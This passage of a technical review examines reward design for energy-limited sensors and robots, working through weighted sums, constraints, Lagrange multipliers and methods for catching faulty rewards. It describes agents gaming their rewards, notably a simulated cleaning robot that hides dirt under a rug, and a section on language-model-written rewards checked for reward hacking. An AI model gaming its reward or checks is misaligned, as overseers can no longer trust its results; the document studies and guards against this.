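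Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates a group of answers to each problem, here sixteen. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If there were only two answers, both wrong, with 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the shorter would score +1 and the longer −1. The scores would be the same whether the weight β was 0.3 or 0.01, because the division cancels it, so the model would learn only to be brief. The same happens with the brevity bonus when all the answers are correct.

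The division limits these scores, to about 3.9 in a group of sixteen, contrary to their claim that the scores can grow without limit as the lengths become more alike. The real problem is that a difference of a few tokens can matter as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

The evidence that penalising wrong answers makes matters worse is weaker. All three runs with that penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. The paper's general formula also has the opposite sign from the explanation, so shorter wrong answers would lose more points. If the program used the formula as printed, the explanation for those three runs cannot be right.

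Lee and colleagues then designed a version that reduces the pressure for brevity when accuracy drops, and report 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with about the same accuracy as the original model. Stopping training earlier would also have helped. After 400 steps, the run with β = 0.01 still solved 87.8% of the problems with an average of 2,879 tokens, about half the original length, but by step 800 its accuracy had fallen to 65.4%.

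## Should energy be weighed against performance or treated as a limit?

Most of the energy rewards described so far are weighted sums, in which a fixed weight sets how much performance a unit of energy is worth. Rioual and colleagues found it hard to choose that weight even for a chest sensor with five settings. This is partly because some compromises between performance and energy use never earn the highest reward, whatever the weight. A designer can instead change the weight while the device runs or learns, or set a limit on energy use and let the agent do as much work as it can within it.

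### The setting that no weight selects

Suppose the score for each setting of the chest sensor is its measurement rate f, which is 1 for a reading every minute, minus w points per milliampere of average current. Harvested energy would add the same amount to every score, so it is left out of the table. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Setting | f | Current | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 6 |
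|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every minute, 32 MHz) | 1 | 0.6278 mA | −0.256 | −1.511 | −2.767 |
| 2 (every minute, 4 MHz) | 1 | 0.4873 mA | **0.025** | −0.949 | −1.924 |
| 3 (every 5 minutes) | 0.2 | 0.2292 mA | −0.258 | **−0.717** | −1.175 |
| 4 (every 20 minutes) | 0.05 | 0.2044 mA | −0.359 | −0.768 | −1.176 |
| 5 (every hour) | 0.017 | 0.1926 mA | −0.369 | −0.754 | **−1.139** |

Action 4 beats action 3 only when w is above 0.15/0.0248, or about 6.0, and beats action 5 only when w is below 0.0333/0.0118, or about 2.8. No weight meets both conditions, so action 4 is never the best choice. At a weight of about 5.0, the best choice changes from action 3 to action 5, and the sensor goes from 288 readings a day to 24.

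The same jump occurs in R1, the reward that combines measurement rate and change in charge through the parameter β. If the largest consumption is scaled to 1, a reading every five minutes is best only when β is between about 0.24 and 0.34. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.24 eliminates eleven of every twelve readings.

Action 4 may still not be a good setting. A sensor that spends 32% of its time on action 3 and the rest on action 5 uses the same current as action 4 but takes 109 readings a day instead of 72. The mixture is better if every reading is equally valuable, but action 4 may be better if the designer wants to avoid long gaps, because it never leaves the wearer unobserved for more than 20 minutes.

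The fault is then in f, which rewards the twelfth reading in an hour as much as the first. If the designer replaces f with the natural logarithm of the number of readings, action 4 ranks first for any weight between about 56 and 93 points per milliampere.

### Methods that can reach the missing compromise

A weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, combines several objectives into a single number. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe this method as common in work with several objectives. Such work tries to find the Pareto front, the set of solutions where improving one objective always worsens another.

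If the sensor must keep a single setting, action 1 is the only one not on the Pareto front, because action 2 takes as many readings with less current. Action 4 is on the front, but in a graph of readings against current it lies below the straight line from action 3 to action 5. A weighted sum never selects a point below such a line, whatever the weights. *gTLO* (2022) calls linear methods incomplete for this reason.

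*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the problem in small simulated worlds. Agents using weighted sums still missed solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front after trying eleven sets of weights. Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of possible outcomes for each action instead of one number, found most of the solutions. In one test it settled after 60,000 steps, while agents using a single score kept learning until about 150,000.

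A designer who wants one compromise rather than the whole front can combine the objectives with a different rule. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. If the ideal for the chest sensor is a rate of 1 and a current of 0.1926 mA, and each extra milliampere counts as 30 points, action 3 falls short by 0.80 on readings and 1.10 on current, action 4 by 0.95 and 0.35, and action 5 by 0.98 and 0. Action 4's largest shortfall, 0.95, is the smallest of the three, so the rule picks action 4.

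gTLO uses thresholds instead. If the sensor may draw at most 0.21 mA, only actions 4 and 5 qualify, and action 4 takes more readings. Rules of this kind apply to totals over a whole run. The value of a total is no longer the sum of the values of its steps, so a designer can't simply put the rule into the reward of an ordinary Q-learning agent.

The dent disappears if the agent may mix its actions at random. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this fact to defend weighted sums, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* confirms that weighted sums can then reach every point on the front. However, at the weight where actions 3 and 5 tie, every mixture of the two earns the same score, so the reward doesn't favour any particular mixture.

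### Weights that follow the battery

Rioual and colleagues varied the weight on saving energy with the battery's charge in their simulated marine buoy. Saving energy should matter more when the battery is low than when it is full.

The buoy floated near Lorient, in France, for 21 simulated days. It carried a wind sensor, an atmospheric sensor, two small solar panels and a beacon that flashed every four seconds in poor light. Every half hour a Q-learning agent chose how often to measure. R6, the first reward, has four bands, with weights that Rioual and colleagues found by trial and error:

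| Battery level | R6 |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | F |
| 50% to 75% | 0.6F + 0.4B |
| 25% to 50% | 0.3F + 0.7B |
| Below 25% | B |

F is the measurement rate and B the battery level. The paper does not specify the scale of F, so the calculations below assume it runs from 0 to 1, like B.

The reward jumps at the edge of each band. A buoy that measures at half its maximum rate earns 0.5 points with its battery just above 75%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 points just below. The lower band gives B more weight, so a buoy at an edge earns more by letting its battery drop slightly whenever B is greater than F. This happens when F is below 0.75 at the 75% edge, below 0.5 at the 50% edge, and below 0.25 at the 25% edge.

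The harm is probably small, since the buoy can earn even more reward above 75% battery by measuring at full speed. But in cloudy weather, when it cannot sustain a high measurement rate, R6 rewards keeping the battery just below 75%, a threshold with no practical importance.

R7 removes the bands by using the battery level itself as the weight:

R7 = F·B + B(1 − B)

At a fixed measurement rate F, R7 rises with the battery charge B until B reaches (F + 1)/2, then falls. A buoy measuring at half rate earns 0.5625 points with its battery at 75% and 0.5 points with it full. A buoy that takes no readings earns the most at 50% charge and nothing at full charge.

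R7 therefore contains a hidden target for the battery's charge. If the sunshine supports an average rate of 0.2, the charge that earns the most reward is 60%, which is also the level that Shresthamali and colleagues chose for their solar node. The target sensibly discourages the buoy from sitting idle with a full battery, but also from storing energy before a dark week, when a full battery would be useful.

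Rioual and colleagues report that R7 reduced the learning time by 81%. The figure evidently comes from comparing two simulations. The agent's behaviour fitted the daily rise and fall of the battery by about day 16 with R6 and in less than three days with R7, and three days is 81% less than sixteen.

One run with each formula is weak evidence. R6's agent had already found a suitable pattern once before day 16, then lost it when the battery reached levels the agent had not experienced before. In another simulation, with a smaller battery, R6's agent followed the daily cycle early on, while R7's agent at first did not. The 81% saving may therefore be due more to chance than to the formula.

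Both rewards build in some of the planning that the agent would otherwise have to do itself. With the buoy's discount factor of 0.8 and half-hour steps, a reward twelve hours away counts for only 0.5% of its value. At dusk, the agent therefore cannot learn to save charge from the readings it will miss before dawn, so the battery term has to make it do so.

But that protection is weak in R7. Measuring at full speed rather than not at all earns B points immediately. Each unit of charge used lowers each later reward by at most 2 points, for a total discounted loss of at most 8 points when γ = 0.8. If half an hour at full speed uses 1% of the battery, the loss is at most 0.08 points, so the buoy should measure at full speed whenever its battery is more than 8% full.

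The reported agent slowed down much earlier than that. As with R1, either the program differed from the printed settings or the agent had not found the best policy. A higher discount factor would give the battery term more influence, but it would also make the agent weight later rewards more heavily, so the term would be less necessary.

### Teaching the task before the saving

The weight can also change during training, as it did for several of the walking robots. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler, two-stage version in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. The agent first learns from the task reward alone, then from the full reward, which includes the penalties.

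The program switches to the second stage once the estimates from the critic, the network that predicts returns, have stayed above a set level for long enough under the policy's actions. It stores both rewards for every step, so the agent can reuse its early experience after the switch.

Freitag and colleagues tried this on 15 simulated tasks, such as running on two legs or balancing a pole on a cart. The task reward was at most 1 point per step, and the penalty was the average size of the motor commands multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. Small commands usually save energy, but the researchers did not measure it.

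Without the penalty, staged and ordinary training gave similar results. At a penalty weight of 1, ordinary agents often failed to learn the task at all, for instance running or spinning an object with a simulated finger. They kept issuing only small commands, which incurred little penalty. The staged agents kept or improved the task reward in nearly every case.

Both kinds of agent finished training on the same full reward, and the staged agents earned more of it in the difficult tasks. The ordinary agents had therefore settled in a local optimum, like the delivery robot that stood still at an energy weight of 1. Staged training cannot help at a weight of 3, because standing still then earns the most reward.

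The benefit came from what the networks had learned before the switch. When Freitag and colleagues reset the networks at that point, performance fell sharply, but deleting the stored experience made little difference. The exact timing was not critical in the three tasks they checked, where switching after an eighth, a third or half of the training also beat ordinary training.

Freitag and colleagues also simulated a mobile robot that earned 100 points for reaching a goal, with further reward terms for steady speed, gentle acceleration and staying near a planned path. With one of two learning algorithms, the staged version kept a high success rate at every penalty weight. It switched stages after an average of 477,000 steps with that algorithm, compared with 170,000 with the other, and they suspect that the later switch helped.

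The experiments included only four runs of each version and no real robots. The designer still has to choose the level that triggers the switch, and the experiments used three different values. Some policies became worse after the switch. This could be a fault in the learning, or it could mean that the full reward favours doing less, which is worth checking before anyone adjusts the schedule.

### A price that adjusts itself

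If a designer knows how much energy a device can spend, a weight is a roundabout way of expressing it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual direct formulation, in which the agent should

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's return, C(π) is the total cost it incurs, such as energy, and d is the limit on that cost. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. The designer no longer has to decide how much a joule is worth in the reward.

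Most algorithms solve the problem by putting a temporary price on the cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent maximises

J(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

After each round of training, the program compares the cost with the limit and corrects the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d])

where η is a small step size. If the policy spends too much, energy becomes more expensive. If it stays below the limit, energy becomes cheaper, down to a price of zero. At any moment the agent is still learning from a weighted sum, but the program searches for the weight.

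The chest sensor's 100 mAh battery must last a week without any harvested energy, so its average current may not exceed 100/168, or 0.595 mA. Actions 1 and 2 both take a reading every minute, but action 1 exceeds the limit. Any energy penalty above zero makes action 2 the better choice, and the agent then meets the requirement. Unlike R3's agent, it has no reason to save more.

If the battery has to last 20 days, the limit is 0.208 mA. The energy penalty rises until it passes 3.1 points per milliampere, where the agent changes from action 2 to action 3. Action 3 still uses too much, so the penalty rises to 5.0, and the agent changes to action 5. Action 5 uses less than the limit, so the penalty slowly falls and the agent returns to action 3.

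The weight on energy use keeps moving back and forth around 5.0, and the sensor spends about 43% of its time on action 3 and the rest on action 5. On average it meets the limit exactly and takes about 137 readings a day, nearly twice as many as with action 4. But if the designer stops the updates and installs whichever policy is current, the sensor will either run out of charge after 18 days or measure only once an hour.

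Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem can arise in very simple tasks. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability.

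No fixed weights reliably produce this policy. If one region gives a higher reward than the other, the agent neglects the other. If both give the same reward but less than the place between them, the agent spends half its time in between, which leaves too little for the two regions. If both give the same reward and more than the place between them, it stays in one of them forever. If all three give the same reward, every policy has the same return, so the rewards don't favour the right one.

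Their solution is to keep updating the penalty weight λ after training, while the device works. During training, the agent learns a policy for every value of λ, which is included in its state. They proved that the device then meets its limits in the long run with probability one, provided that some policy stays strictly within them. The return also comes within a small margin of the best, and the margin shrinks with the step size. Updating λ takes a sensor node very little extra work, since it only has to compare its recent consumption with its budget.

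### Constraints on walking robots

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) instead made speed the limit and power the quantity to minimise. They trained a simulated Minitaur, the four-legged robot mentioned earlier, to maintain at least a target speed using as little power as possible. For comparison, they trained other robots with fixed weights on power and no extra reward for exceeding the target. The table shows the results for a target of 0.5 metres per second.

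| Weight on power | Speed above or below target | Average power penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | −0.50 m/s | 61 W |
| 0.001 | +0.13 m/s | 251 W |
| 0.0003 | +0.13 m/s | 333 W |
| 0.0001 | +0.26 m/s | 808 W |
| Learned | +0.05 m/s | 143 W |

With the largest weight, the robot stood still. With the smaller weights, it went faster than necessary and used far more power than the robot with a learned multiplier. At a target of 0.1 metres per second, however, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.001 used slightly less power, 104 watts against 127, but fell just short of the required speed. A designer who tried many more weights might find a good one for each target, but would have to repeat the search whenever the target changed.

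A minimum average speed also lets a robot sprint and then rest. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to set the weight between speed and energy use separately for each state, so that the robot had to keep up its expected speed in every state. The robot stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power than with a single weight, which made it alternate between moving too slowly and too fast during training.

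In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the limit on energy instead and tested the result on BRUCE, a real humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall that weighs 4.8 kilograms. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, they limited the robot's motors to 60 joules in 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 watts. A second constraint kept the movements of the left and right legs symmetrical.

Huang and colleagues first tried nine fixed energy weights, from 0.001 to 0.1. The smaller weights saved too little energy, and the larger ones made the simulated robot unstable, so it often fell. With a learned weight, the robot met the energy limit over ten training runs and rarely fell. The printed update rule for this weight has the wrong sign and would lower the weight when the robot used too much energy, but the reported results fit the correct version. On the real robot, they report 2.3 times less energy use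 than with a fixed energy penalty, and about six times less than with a conventional controller.

The learned weight on energy may explain only part of the gain. P3O, another method in the same comparison, adds a fixed penalty only when the robot exceeds a limit. It also met both limits, though it needed more training. This suggests that much of the gain came from not penalizing the robot for energy use within the limit.

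The designers still had to choose the 60-joule limit. They lowered the limit in steps and checked whether the robot could still walk, which took about four hours. A limit in joules is easier to discuss than a weight of 0.03 because an engineer can compare it with the capacity of the battery. But the limit has to be realistic. If no walking policy can meet it, the penalty on energy use keeps growing until it outweighs everything else in the reward.

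A robot can meet any energy limit by standing still, so the reward must still favour walking. In BRUCE's reward, the term for forward speed does little to encourage it. The target speed is only 0.1 metres per second, so a motionless robot loses only about 0.11 of the 1.2 points available. The incentive to move must come mostly from other terms, which reward lifting the feet at the right moments.

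The choice between limiting energy and limiting performance depends on whether the owner gains from leftover energy. For a solar node, the designer can set an energy budget and maximise the number of useful readings within it. For a heated building, it is better to set a minimum temperature and minimise consumption. Neither arrangement rewards the agent for doing better than its limit. If the owner would accept a slightly colder room for a much lower bill, a weight describes that preference better than a constraint.

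### A robot that hid the dirt

Constraints can also target a known form of cheating. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a robot that moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so the robot earns as much for hiding dirt as for picking it up. The true reward counts only the pieces that reach the bin.

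Osei trained one agent on the sensor's count. After 500 attempts, it covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. A second agent lost 2 points each time it covered a piece, and another 2 if it ended an attempt still carrying any. Covering a piece earned only 1 point, so doing it was now a net loss. After 800 attempts, this agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

The two agents differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for longer and learned from 20 recorded attempts in which the robot delivered the dirt properly. These recordings made up half of every batch of training data. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the recordings, and the agent's results drifted back towards those of the first agent. The recordings evidently mattered, and without an agent that had them but no penalty, nobody can tell how much the penalty contributed.

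Osei fixed the multiplier at 2, and the program never adjusted it to meet a limit, so in effect she subtracted an ordinary penalty from the reward. She used only one arrangement of dirt and bin, and acknowledges that the fix may not work in others.

The published scores are also inconsistent. Both robots start from the same position and end with 23 clean-looking cells, but one receives credit for clearing two cells and the other for three. Although Osei describes the second robot as abandoning no dirt, she penalises it for one offence in the scores. It covered nothing, so it must have finished holding a piece of dirt.

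Her most useful result comes from counting pieces of dirt. Every piece that vanishes from the sensor's view has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's hands, and the last two count as offences. The sensor's gain therefore equals the number of pieces delivered to the bin plus the number of offences. If a program allows at most K offences, the robot must have delivered at least the sensor's gain minus K. This minimum holds in every attempt, whereas a penalty only makes offences less attractive.

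### Limits on individual actions

A program can enforce such a cap by removing an action from the agent's list, which researchers call action masking. Osei proposes this but did not test it. In her grid, the program could block the rug after K uses. But even with no rugs, the robot could finish holding one piece of dirt, so masking that action alone guarantees only that the robot delivers all but one of the pieces it clears.

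On a sensor node, a mask could forbid optional readings when the charge is below 10%, or forbid sleeping for more than an hour. These rules need no weight or multiplier, and they apply from the start of training. With a penalty for an empty battery, the agent learns to avoid that state only after the battery has run out.

A multiplier normally limits only average energy use. If a node uses 80 mAh in half the weeks and needs 120 mAh in the other half, it averages 100 mAh, but a 100 mAh battery will run out in the weeks that need 120. *Saute RL* (2022) aims for limits that hold in practically every run, and includes the unused part of the budget in the agent's state. The agent can then cut back in a week of high demand before the budget runs out.

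Hard limits can also conflict. If a node must not sleep for more than an hour or let its charge fall below 10%, a long dark spell will eventually force it to break one of these rules. The designer has to decide in advance which rule it should break, and so has to rank energy against performance again.

### When the limit measures the wrong thing

An energy limit restricts only the energy use that is measured. Huang and colleagues could not measure the robot BRUCE's total energy use during training, so they counted each motor's torque multiplied by its speed. A motor holding a knee bent without moving has zero speed, so this measure counts it as using no energy, although it draws current and heats up. A robot could therefore stay within the 60-joule limit while draining its battery in a deep crouch. BRUCE instead learned to walk with straighter knees and lighter steps, but the limit alone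 would not have prevented the crouch.

A poor measure can do more damage as a limit than as a term in a weighted sum. With a small fixed weight, an agent may ignore the measure because the rest of the reward matters more. With a limit, a learned weight keeps rising until the agent complies, and the easiest way to comply may be one that the designer overlooked. If Osei's robot could push dirt under a sofa, a strict ban on pushing it under rugs would make the robot more likely to use the sofa.

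Suppose the chest sensor's designer wants a reading every 20 minutes, and so tells the agent to use as little energy as possible while taking at least 72 readings a day. The agent uses the least energy by measuring every five minutes for about four and a half hours and once an hour for the rest of the day. This draws 0.199 mA, slightly less than the 0.204 mA of action 4, and meets the requirement, but most of the readings are bunched together. If the designer instead limits the gap between readings to 20 minutes, the agent that uses the least energy will choose action 4, which it would not choose under any weighting of energy against performance.

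## How can a designer find a faulty reward before the system is deployed?

If a chest sensor takes all 72 of its daily readings in one part of the day and still meets its designer's requirement exactly, the fault lies in the requirement. Designers usually discover such faults by training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

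### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

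Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain task reward, which gave 1 point for every step without hunger. Nearly all the experts shaped the reward anyway, and they tried an average of four versions each. In the easiest layouts, with food and water close together, 25 of the 30 final rewards scored the right policy highest. Only 14 did so in every layout, so 53% of the experts had misstated the task.

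One expert gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but the policy that scores highest is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent is then always hungry but thirsty only about 10% of the time, so it earns about 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points per step. If the food is nine steps away, even a successful trip earns 2.7 points on the way there and about 10 during the meal, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and on six trips out of ten the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. Most experts (83%) ranked situations in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

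Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. Each of these experts had tried and rejected a reward that did better than their final one when tested with at least one of three standard algorithms. A difference of only four steps without hunger per attempt was enough to count as better, and each expert's rewards allowed several comparisons, so chance may explain some of the cases.

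In a larger experiment, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the agents' success during training. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward that works well in a trial may therefore fail when somebody changes the settings.

### Seven rewards that favour a crash

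A designer can find some faults without training the system. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for rewards and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined in detail. One check compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives properly until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher return. This happens when the reward for completing half the journey is larger than the penalty for crashing.

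The other two rewards failed a test of how much crash risk is acceptable under each reward. Suppose a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, or p = 5/6. Driving therefore has the higher expected return even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per crash. For all nine rewards, the break-even crash rate was higher than their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, driving would be preferable to parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, for which this standard is too harsh.

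The same calculation works for power failures. In Ember, one failure cancelled the reward for 100 detected events, so detecting 20 more events a day exactly offsets one extra failure every five days. The building's owner can judge whether that trade-off is acceptable without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

Two more checks are for shaping that may change the best policy and for loopholes that trained agents have found. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none identified which part of the reward was the true objective. The last four checks can warn of a fault but not prove one. They cover outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and missing details such as the discount factor. Only one of the ten publications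 examined in detail described its problem completely.

### Working through a sensor reward

To apply the comparison of drives to a sensor, a designer can write down a few schedules. For example, a solar node might have a battery that holds enough charge for 40 readings. Its panel supplies enough energy for 6 readings an hour during the 12 sunny hours and no energy during the 12 dark hours. The node can take up to 10 readings an hour. The proposed reward for each hour is 0.1 points per reading plus the battery level at the end of the hour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

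The table gives each schedule's undiscounted return over a day. It leaves out the energy the node uses while asleep. Under every schedule, the node ends the day with the charge it started with, so it can repeat the schedule indefinitely.

| Schedule | Readings per day | Sum of battery levels | Return at 0.1 per reading | Return at 0.2 per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: 3 readings every hour | 72 | 13.2 | 20.4 | 27.6 |
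| Lazy: 1 reading every hour | 24 | 21.8 | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| Wasteful: as many as the charge allows, so none at night | 72 | 0 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Idle: no readings | 0 | 24 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The designer wants the good schedule to rank first and the idle one last, with the other two in either order. At 0.1 points per reading, the lazy schedule ranks first, and even the idle one earns more than the good one. At 0.2, the good schedule ranks first, but the wasteful one still earns less than the idle one. The idle schedule belongs in every such table because almost any agent can do nothing, even before it has learned anything else.

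Next, the designer varies the weights and units. The good schedule outscores the idle one only when a reading earns more than about 0.18 points, so a weight of 0.2 leaves little margin for a smaller battery or a weaker panel. If the program measured the battery level in per cent, the idle schedule would score far higher than the good one. The calculation should use the numbers the agent receives, after any clipping or rescaling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the reward separately before training and warns that normalisation can hide or distort the penalty for unsafe behaviour.

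If the reward includes a bonus, the designer looks for a loop of actions that earns it repeatedly and adds up all the rewards around that loop, as with the soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball. The designer then repeats the calculation with the discount factor the agent will use in training, since a low discount factor can reverse the ranking, as it did for the soil sensor at dusk.

At 0.2 points per reading, the reward still favours a bad schedule, in which the node sleeps all night and takes 6 readings in every sunny hour. The node takes 72 readings a day, as many as on the good schedule, but its battery stays full and it earns 38.4 points. Because both schedules take the same number of readings, the bad one earns 10.8 points more whatever the weight on readings. The reward depends on readings and charge but not on the gaps between readings, much as the battery target did not account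 for swings in the duty cycle.

One repair is to remove the battery level from the reward and give √n points for n readings in an hour, so that each further reading in the same hour adds less. The good schedule then earns 41.6 points, the night-sleeping and wasteful ones 29.4 each, the lazy one 24 and the idle one 0. In this simple model, the designer can prove that no schedule beats the good one in the long run, because the panel supplies energy for 72 readings a day and spreading them evenly gives the largest sum of square roots. Such a proof is seldom possible with real weather and hardware.

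### A second measure of success

The designer also needs a measure of performance that is not part of the agent's reward. For the solar node, this could be the longest gap between readings, or the share of events detected by a mains-powered sensor beside it that the node also detects. The node that sleeps at night would earn an excellent return but have a gap of more than twelve hours.

The return is still useful for telling a faulty reward from poor learning, because the designer can compare it with what the good schedule would earn, as with the handwritten program for the delivery robot. Knox and colleagues found that only three of the eight publications with shaping reported the return, which made it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from imperfect learning.

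The second measure becomes less reliable if the designer uses it too often. After twenty revisions made to shorten the longest gap under last year's weather, a short gap under that weather is only weak evidence that the reward is sound. Weather from a different year, which the designer has not looked at during the revisions, gives a better test.

### Scoring agreement with people

With dozens of schedules, a designer needs a quicker way to compare rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (a trajectory is one recorded course of behaviour). A person compares pairs of trajectories, the program compares the same pairs by their returns, and the coefficient is

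(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X₀ the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The sensor's designer has a preference in five pairs of schedules in the table. At 0.1 points per reading, the reward ranks two pairs correctly and three incorrectly, for a coefficient of −0.2. At 0.2 points, it ranks four correctly and one incorrectly, for 0.6. If the designer adds the night-sleeping schedule, ranked below the good one and above the idle one, the coefficient drops from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43. The reward hasn't changed, so a high coefficient is reassuring only if the trajectories being compared are well chosen. The coefficient also counts every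 mistake equally, whether the reward misorders two similar schedules or ranks a crash above staying parked.

Earlier measures of this kind needed a true reward for comparison, which designers who need help usually lack. Adding potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided all the trajectories start from the same distribution of states. In a study with 11 practitioners choosing between rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent, access to the coefficient raised the rate of successful choices by 41%.

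Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could watch 15 pairs of video clips, knew which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and saw the returns their weights gave. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with this help, the practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average, which led the researchers to develop a method that learns the reward directly from the expert's preferences.

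*CriticHack* (2026) describes a check for rewards that score a robot's behaviour from images. The researchers run the untrained or partly trained policy for 120 to 512 attempts, whereas one training run takes 5,040. They then compare the average reward for attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object with the averages for successes and for all attempts. In nine studies, training on the rewards the check flagged led to more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward, and training on the others did not. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check depends on mistakes the initial policy already makes, so it offers little protection against a trick that appears only later.

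### Inferring the goal and checking rules

A reward can be right in the conditions its designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere, as many of the experts' rewards were when food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The program treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal:

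P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term is the probability that a designer with this goal, thinking of the test conditions, would have written this reward. Suppose a designer tests a sensor only in summer, when there is enough sun for readings around the clock, and rewards the number of readings. The designer might have wanted as many readings as possible, or no long gaps between them. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand and equally likely to lead to this reward, each still has a probability of one half. In winter the two goals call for different schedules, so the program can choose a schedule that is acceptable for both or ask the designer. But if its list of possible goals doesn't include avoiding gaps, it can't infer that goal.

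Designers can also state what the reward must do and let a program look for exceptions. In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues describe the reward as a set of state machines, which are diagrams of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then tests whether the reward obeys the designer's rules for every combination of inputs in a simplified model of the environment. If it finds an exception, it displays the case so the designer can correct the reward. Software then turns the checked state machines into a monitor that runs beside the agent, follows its behaviour and issues the rewards.

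For the solar node, one rule might require a negative reward whenever more than an hour has passed since the last reading. The checker would find an exception in the original formula, because a sleeping node with a full battery earns 1 point. The designer would only need to know that long gaps are bad, without having to imagine the night-sleeping schedule. Rules about single steps can still miss faults that arise when rewards add up. For example, the expert whose agent drank forever could have checked that the agent earned the least when hungry and thirsty and the most when neither, and the reward would have passed.

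### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can write rewards as program code. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, had GPT-4 propose hundreds of rewards, trained agents on them in parallel simulations and refined the most successful ones. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote a reward for each task. The PPO algorithm trained an agent on it for 500 attempts, and a program checked the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts, the program warned of possible reward hacking. If the average reward and the success rate were both below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. Claude Haiku could revise its reward up to three times before the full training run.

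The table shows success rates in three of the nine grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Reward | Fetch a key and open a door | Corridor with a key | Cross a strip of lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
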